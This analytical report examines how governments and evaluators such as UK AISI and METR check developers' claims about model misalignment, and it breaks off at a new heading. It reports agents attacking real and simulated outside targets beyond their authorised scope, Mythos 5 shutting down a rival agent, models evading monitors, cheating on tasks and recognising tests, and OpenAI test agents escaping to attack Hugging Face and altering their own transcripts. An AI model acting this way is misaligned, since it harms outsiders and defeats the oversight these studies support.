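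Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so it misbehaved in one of its 35 runs (3%), while Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 (21%). These figures are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

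The report established that a behaviour had occurred, but it did not test a claim by either developer. UK AISI's agents had internet access by design, unlike the Claude models in the break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed a few days before the report. A belief that they were offline is therefore a less convincing explanation for the agents' behaviour, although they could still have mistaken real people for part of the exercise.

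Outsiders can check some of this without access to the models. The worst actions took place on GitHub, a public code-sharing platform, and GitHub confirmed that some of them violated its terms of service. OpenAI published an account of Sol's two actions. However, the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and neither developer sells the models in the configurations that the institute tested. Readers have good reason to believe that the main events happened, but they have to trust the institute's search of the other 112 runs.

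In that search, the institute was also investigating its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access without telling them to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July. The institute disclosed these failings, but it still had an interest in how much of the blame fell on the models, so it planned an independent review by METR.

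### Testing GPT-6 Astra before its release

UK AISI then built a simulation to find out whether other models would behave the same way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models in this simulation. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by corrupting software it depends on. The institute tested Astra before its public release.

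A language model wrote 100 scenarios. In each, an agent had to solve a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack, and the public internet was not among them. Most scenarios began with a summary of the agent's supposed earlier work, so the researchers could study a late stage of a long task without running the whole task. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, generated realistic responses to the agent's commands. The institute ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off.

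GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on a simulated outside target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The instructions did not suggest such an attack. The rates could have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the agent was stuck on an early step.

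The researchers also added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions in the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so much of Astra's behaviour seems to have depended on how it interpreted incomplete instructions. The Help Net Security headline is misleading if readers connect it with the 29.2%, because those runs did not include the explicit rule. The four attacks that occurred despite the rule are harder to excuse, as are the runs in which Astra attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope in its own reasoning.

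Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs of the same ten scenarios, which neither of the older models ever did. It always received an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A person might reasonably read the message the same way, so the 44% alone is weak evidence of misalignment. Astra also sometimes went ahead after recognising that the message was probably automatic, which is more worrying.

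The main weakness of the test is that Astra often noticed it was in a simulation. It correctly pointed out errors in the simulated environment and sometimes used them to justify an attack, so it might attack less often if it thought the targets were real. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour dangerous, because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Some of the errors it claimed to find did not exist. In one run, it said a 64-character string had only 63 characters and was therefore fake. The result is good evidence that Astra would break the rules of an exercise, but the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would attack on the real internet.

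The institute's findings conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. But the institute found a situation in which Astra was clearly worse than Sol, so OpenAI's claim does not hold in general.

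Customers could have missed the independent findings when the model came out. Socket, which sells software-security tools, complained that OpenAI left the findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI included them in the system card it published on 3 September, but they came from an early version of the test with a less realistic simulation. UK AISI published its full report on 28 September.

Outsiders can check the test's design but not its result. Souly and colleagues published their method, five randomly chosen starting scenarios, and hand-picked extracts from Astra's chain of thought. They adapted an open-source tool for the simulation, so another team could build something similar and run it on the public version of Astra. But OpenAI's filters would probably block much of the behaviour, and the team could not examine the full chain of thought, so a failure to reproduce the attacks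 would not show that the institute was wrong.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked a real person

In October 2026 UK AISI returned to the July incident to investigate whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, started from the point in the original transcript just before the model submitted its malicious code. They had the model's earlier work summarised, as happens routinely in long tasks, and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly what it was doing.

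With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Its clearly invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. However, the edited summaries contained contradictory information, which the model noticed in at least one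 run. A model that has to reconcile contradictory notes may behave differently from one that has clear evidence from the start.

Anthropic had drawn a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 from separate incidents, so UK AISI's work supports a developer's unflattering account of its own model. The two organisations shared findings during the investigation. A few researchers at each read the full transcripts, and a larger group read redacted versions. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts. The institute could not establish what caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they lacked the training information needed to test this.

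They also ran the simulated supply-chain test on eight models. The results below show how often each tried to deliver malicious code, and the main stated reason when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
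| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might carry on. Anthropic's newer models have low scores and usually gave better reasons for stopping, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had better intentions or were better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion of a test in only 2% of runs.

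### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Commission can examine a model without the developer's invitation. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information from developers. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it lacks enough information to judge whether the developer complies. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

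The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses access or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers could give the Commission some of what UK AISI lacked. To find out why a model on the European market kept attacking outsiders, the Commission could demand information about how the developer had trained it, provided that this was relevant to the developer's legal duties, whereas UK AISI can only ask. But the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore examine GPT-6 Astra once OpenAI offered it in the EU, but probably not a research model such as Hacker-Opus. For unreleased models, UK AISI's voluntary arrangements may give it better access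 than the Commission has by law.

The Commission does not appear to have published any evaluation under these powers. It may have requested information without announcing it, since the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential material. For the same reason, the Commission could obtain everything it needed to judge a misalignment claim and still publish only a short decision on whether the developer had complied.

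### How independent the institutes are

Government institutes are well suited to handling evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Their staff can work with classified information and other security agencies, so a developer has less reason to withhold a transcript containing a working cyberattack. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network UK AISI used for its December test.

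The institutes also have no product to sell or fee to lose, and the Astra report is good evidence that this matters. UK AISI contradicted one of OpenAI's main claims about its new flagship within a month of the launch, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra later, before its release. But this is one case, and readers cannot know whether an institute has ever softened or dropped a finding to stay on good terms with a developer.

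Developers can also restrict voluntary access for good reasons. CyberScoop reported that, after the July incident, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing. Closer supervision makes sense when a test can cause harm outside the laboratory, but it could also give the developer more say over which tests take place. Many of the findings described here came from tests with unusually few restrictions.

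On the public evidence, political influence is a more serious concern for CAISI than for UK AISI. CAISI rewrote its agreements to fit the current administration's priorities, which are mainly national security and competition with other countries. An institute with those priorities could do excellent work and still rarely test for misalignment. The White House has also kept its framework for voluntary testing secret, which makes it harder to see what the US government is looking for.

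Britain's Prime Minister received the results of the December test before calling for a clear line to keep AI under human control, and the institute published them the next day. This suggests the government may have influenced when the results came out, but it is not evidence that anyone changed them.

The two institutes could do more to check each other's work. CAISI has its own agreement with OpenAI, and the institutes still work together. In July 2026 they jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. If OpenAI agreed, CAISI could repeat the Astra test with the filters off and access to the full chain of thought, using new scenarios and a different model to run the simulation. Readers would then have results from two governments without OpenAI having to publish anything.

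## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk report

An outsider can check a developer's claims about a model without testing the model, by reviewing the developer's risk report. In it, the developer describes how its models might contribute to a catastrophe and makes a case for how likely that is. METR has repeatedly reviewed such reports for Anthropic since 2025. Its reviews describe what private material METR saw, where it disagreed, and how much control Anthropic had over what METR published.

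### How a review works

The developer writes its argument and marks the passages it wants to keep from the public. Under a confidentiality agreement, the evaluator reads the unredacted version, usually with other internal documents. It then sends questions, and the developer replies with further evidence, in writing or in calls with staff. Both sides may revise their documents during this exchange. The developer reads the evaluator's review before publication, mainly to check that it reveals nothing confidential. The published review gives an opinion on the argument and on any cuts the developer made to its report.

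METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) set the pattern for later reviews. For each main claim, METR rates whether Anthropic presented enough evidence and whether the reasoning supports the claim, then says whether it agrees. It can therefore agree with a claim but find the argument for it poor. METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning serious enough for it to reject the report's main conclusion. It raised no critical objections in its October 2025, March 2026 or May 2026 reviews.

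METR judges redactions by considering what they cover, whether the stated reasons fit, whether the redactions reasonably balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affects any of METR's disagreements. In October 2025, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could at least be fairly sure that nothing was missing elsewhere.

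This opinion covers only text that the developer redacted from its report. Anthropic also privately told METR things that were never in the report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did not consider whether the report should have included them. A developer could in principle get a favourable opinion on its redactions by leaving an awkward fact out of the draft instead of redacting it.

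### The assurance checklist

Some facts about training affect how an evaluator should interpret every test result, but the evaluator cannot check them. For this reason, METR used an assurance checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The evaluator lists the assumptions it would like to make, and the developer says whether it can confirm each one. The answers are company attestations, which are formal statements the evaluator relies on in place of its own checks.

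METR gave Anthropic a similar checklist during the pilot review and published the questions. It asked Anthropic to confirm that no training had quietly reduced the model's dangerous capabilities, because otherwise a low score might not mean the model was weak. The checklist also included the assumption that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible pieces of text, which could let it reason without writing anything down. METR also asked whether Anthropic had ever seen the model deliberately perform badly during training, and whether its monitoring would have caught this. Finally, METR asked whether researchers knew anything else essential that Anthropic had not shared.

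Several questions concerned the chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing about deception or reward hacking there, the model may learn to stop mentioning them without changing its behaviour. Monitors that read the chain of thought would then be less reliable.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. This is probably the best evidence that METR's questions were worth asking, because they led Anthropic to correct a mistake in something its argument depended on. But METR relied on Anthropic to investigate and to report an answer that weakened Anthropic's own case.

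METR has acknowledged that it had to assume good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The reviews can therefore catch honest mistakes, weak reasoning and overconfidence, but they can't be relied on to catch deliberate deception. METR is hardly unusual in this by the standards of Brundage and colleagues' scheme.

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen what the company had written. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with Anthropic's answers. One interview is very weak evidence about a company, particularly if the employee volunteered.

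One reply to the problem of good faith is that a developer's written claims can later be contradicted. A company can easily defend a general assurance that its model is safe, but a written statement that it had never penalised a certain kind of reasoning would be much harder to defend if an employee, a leaked document or one of its own later publications showed otherwise. For this sort of reason, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers. Anthropic later published some information about pressure on the chain of thought in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

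The reply is reasonable, but it works better when the answers are public. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, or even say which assumptions the company had confirmed, so an outside researcher who found contrary evidence would not know that the company had said otherwise. The threat of exposure also does little to deter a false answer about something that only a few people know.

### The pilot review of October 2025

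In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They presented the report as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. They considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was low: Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

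METR worked on the review from 20 August to late October. It saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early Opus 4 checkpoint.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. A model may have to write out its plan for a complicated act of sabotage, where a monitor can read it, but METR pointed out that recognising a test or acting on a bad motive might be simple enough to do without writing anything. If Opus 4 learned to do this in training, its transcripts would show no sign of it, and the alignment tests would be less informative than Anthropic claimed. METR thought this unlikely to create a significant risk,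 partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, though that reason weakens as models become more capable.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed on two smaller points. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to use the reward hacks that Anthropic caught, which could have taught the model to conceal them. Anthropic argued against this by noting that the model's mentions of hacking had fallen at the same rate as the hacking itself, whereas a model learning to hide its hacking would stop mentioning it sooner. METR replied that nobody knows what the two rates should be in a model that is learning to hide. Anthropic had also shown that auditors could find problems in deliberately misaligned models, but METR considered those problems so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was unsurprising.

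Anthropic changed its risk report substantially in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR's published verdict applies to the revised report, so readers see only some of the problems that Anthropic fixed because of the review.

The public version left out technical details of training, data filtering, differences between models and the state of internal research. METR thought all of these cuts were justified, and only those about differences between models affected its assessment. They included an estimate of the increase in effective compute, the amount of computation a model's performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. METR used this information to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the conclusions also applied to Opus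 4.1. It could not directly verify the compute estimates, which came from Anthropic, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of them.

Anthropic reviewed METR's document before publication and made no changes. METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for confidential information and would not try to approve the conclusions.

### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

In 2026 METR began to publish reviews of a developer's risk report from both before and after revision. Anthropic sent it a draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February, METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR recommends that people read its review of the first version, because that review covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

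METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, as well as another draft critique by the internal team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR mentions no assurance checklist or staff interviews in its account of the process, so the check seems to have been lighter than the pilot on those points.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with two major objections. First, Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it affected behaviour. Second, METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had used different equipment and checks for the two models. But because the tests missed some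 minor misbehaviour, it is more plausible that they also missed something serious.

The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to do serious harm on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and had few direct measurements of how well the model could reason without writing its thoughts down. METR's unpublished preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning switched off, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6.

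METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how little its verdicts on the four central claims changed after Anthropic's revisions:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Its alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
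| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Agree | Agree |

The second and third rows matter most for a misalignment claim. METR accepted that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found none, but it did not accept that Anthropic would have found them if they existed. METR still agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk, though it said its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

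Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's other concerns. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments for any that rewarded seeking power, and METR at first considered the information about this scan a significant weakness. Anthropic then told METR more about the results, including that the scan had failed on 4% of environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue to minor.

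In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Neither these problems nor the failed scans appeared in the version of the report that METR first received. The public learned of both from METR's review.

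After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of misalignment, although other training stages could also cause it. Both major objections remained. Answering them would have required new experiments, which are harder to fit into a three-week revision than better explanations. METR also recommended practical changes, such as monitoring nearly all internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from about 10%.

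METR considered Anthropic's five redactions broadly appropriate, though it thought the company could publish some information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, so the review is easier to assess than the pilot, whose conclusion about Opus 4.1 depended on redacted information.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but the only redaction was METR's rewording of a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. If METR did so and Anthropic then vetoed the review, outsiders could notice that it never appeared, but they would not know what it contained.

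### When the evidence did not support the conclusion

METR's May 2026 review was more critical than its earlier ones. It covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). This claim concerns the model's capabilities rather than its goals, but it raises the same problem for readers, because Anthropic based a public conclusion on a private survey.

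METR had criticised this same survey in March. For the new review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up its research, and an internal review of the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several serious weaknesses.

The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%, so even 16 "unlikely" answers could not establish that the chance was very low.

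The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic told employees in the opening lines that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a certain capability level, and a table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then messaged the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

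Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. METR had missed the problem in March, when it wrote, based on what Anthropic had published, that all five changed their answers. The error became clear only when Anthropic shared details about the individual responses, which is a good argument for giving reviewers the records behind a summary.

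METR also pointed out that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation of research, but progress could accelerate dangerously before that point. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, mainly its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field during months of public use.

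Reviewers can sensibly rely on evidence from public use only if the model has been released. If Anthropic had offered the same survey as evidence about an unreleased model, METR would have had much less reason to agree. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have demanded much more information and might have classed some of its objections as critical.

METR again wrote two versions of its review. It dropped one significant and one minor issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey. Anthropic had the same veto as in March but made no redactions. That Anthropic let METR publish such a critical review is some evidence that it was not using the veto to suppress bad news. However, the review still supported Anthropic's overall conclusion, so this did not test what would happen if METR concluded that a model was dangerous.

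### The misalignment review of October 2026

ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from its own models from "very low" to "low". The company's new risk report dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model used inside the company. In one experiment, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

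The argument had also become more complicated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguished misalignment the company already knew about from misalignment it might have missed, and misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argued that severe, unknown misalignment affecting behaviour everywhere was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the other kinds. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which had been one of METR's main concerns in both earlier sabotage reviews.

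METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and considered the review relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic agreed to give METR much deeper access, so they did not have it for this review. METR therefore had less material than in any of the earlier reviews, even though Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk and one of the main models had never been public.

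In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi writes, apparently about this review, that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers had only the report, so they could not check the facts Anthropic gave them against transcripts or training records. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance to a reader who doubts that Anthropic's tests would have found a problem in Model 2.

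Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions. METR used its deeper access in its November review of the same report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

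## Evaluators' own tests and incident investigations

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic had gathered. Evaluators can also gather evidence themselves, by testing a developer's models or examining records after an incident. They can then look at raw results instead of a developer's summary, but they still need the developer to give them access, and the developer often decides what they may examine.

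### Testing by a partner and by a competitor

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of anti-scheming training, which aims to stop a model from taking covert actions such as hiding a mistake or secretly breaking a rule. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

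Some of this improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests, since o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned being tested. The researchers also found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. An evaluator with access only to the released model could not have measured this rise, because doing so required checkpoints from the run.

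Apollo's co-authorship makes the study more credible than a paper by OpenAI alone. Apollo's researchers worked with the results, so readers do not have to rely only on OpenAI's description of them, and Apollo would damage its own reputation by publishing something it knew to be false. But co-authors settle their disagreements before they publish, so readers see only what both sides agreed to say. METR's reviews, by contrast, list the points on which METR and Anthropic disagreed. Apollo and OpenAI also both had an interest in the training method working. They still published the figures on evaluation awareness, which weaken their main result, and that is some reason to trust the rest of the paper.

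A competitor has less reason to be lenient when testing a model. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported the results of running their own tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, they looked for problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models that would have interfered with the tests.

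Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were generally good at prioritising the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). The Claude models did especially well on some groups of scheming tests and especially badly on others, so a single overall score would have been misleading.

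Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by making OpenAI's models look as good as its own, so its praise is fairly strong evidence. Criticism from a competitor deserves more caution, although other researchers could check much of it because the models were public. The companies were testing each other at the same time, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

This arrangement would be much harder to extend to private models, because a developer is unlikely to show a direct competitor an unreleased model or its training records. Even with public models, the results soon went out of date. Both companies released newer models after the tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Each said its new model had improved on the earlier ones, but the exchange gave readers no independent evidence of this.

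### Testing four companies' internal models

A non-profit evaluator can get access that a competitor could not. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally, what the models could do, and how quickly capabilities were improving.

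METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its private information METR could disclose. In May, METR published a report covering all four companies. It had assessed them over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of timing the assessment to an upcoming model release, as many evaluators do. This let it include models that the public might never use.

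METR mainly asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). Its evidence included its own tests, private information from the companies, published research and an earlier exercise to find weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

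METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It did not claim that any agent had done so. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them, but METR expected the robustness to increase substantially in the following months. Outsiders would find these conclusions hard to check because they depend on private information from four companies and on how METR weighed it.

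METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve it. This gave METR more freedom than it had that spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of its risk reports. METR still warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

One weakness of the Frontier Risk Report was its treatment of redactions. Companies could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore cannot see where most of the cuts are, whereas in the 2025 pilot review METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut. METR may have been right that the cuts did not affect its overall conclusion, but some might matter to a reader with a different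 question, such as how well one particular company monitors its agents.

METR also held back to stay on good terms with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it thought the missing material was fairly important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but the report would favour the companies if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

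### What silent exit hides

Until a company approved the use of any of its private information, it could also leave the project without METR telling the public. This apparently let a company read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay.

Silent exit creates a selection effect, because developers with bad results have more reason to leave. Suppose 100 developers take part and 20 have a serious problem. Half of those 20 leave when they see the evaluator's findings, and 10% of the other 80 leave for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of staff time. The published report would then cover 82 developers, of which 10 (about 12%) have a serious problem, compared with 20% of those that started. The industry would look safer than it was, even if every statement in the report were true.

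Keeping the exits secret also deprives readers of useful evidence, because they cannot distinguish a developer that left from one that never took part. In this example, 10 of the 18 developers that leave have a serious problem. A reader who knew that a developer had left would therefore put its chance of having a serious problem at 56%, nearly three times the original figure.

On its website, METR lists Amazon and the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report among those with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. Amazon's listing may refer to other work, but because METR promised to stay silent, readers cannot rule out that Amazon withdrew from the report.

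All four companies in the report stayed even though METR's conclusion was unflattering, so they were evidently willing to tolerate some bad news. It probably helped that METR gave one conclusion for the whole group, so no company faced the criticism alone. A company might behave differently if METR found something much worse about it than about its competitors.

A company's option to withdraw can affect a report even if the company never uses it. An evaluator that knows the company can leave at any time, and take its information with it, has a strong reason not to argue too hard over a redaction.

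The simplest remedy would be to name the participants at the start. Anthropic did something similar in the Opus 4.6 review by letting METR say publicly that the review was under way. However, fewer companies might agree to take part if they were named. METR says it offered silent exit partly because it needs good relationships with companies. That is understandable in a first attempt, but the case for silent exit will be weaker once companies know what the process involves. METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026.

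### Three visits to OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models, running as agents, left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, known as a flag.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives preliminary answers to seven questions, including how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. METR accepted no payment but, by its own estimate, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

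OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but they spent six days there over three visits, mainly because the first set of data was incomplete. That set consisted of messages from an unsanctioned message board that the agents had used, and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time.

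On the second visit, METR tested how complete the transcripts were. It took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and METR could identify the author of only three. OpenAI later repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agents behind six more.

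This check is valuable because METR could compare the messages with the transcripts instead of taking OpenAI's word that the data was complete. However, OpenAI supplied both, and the check would not have revealed activity missing from both.

The extra data also changed METR's findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully altered parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained such changes, which were all small experiments and obvious once METR looked for them. METR could not rule out more ambitious tampering. If the investigation had ended after two days, the investigators would have treated some altered records as accurate.

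### What the agents did and why

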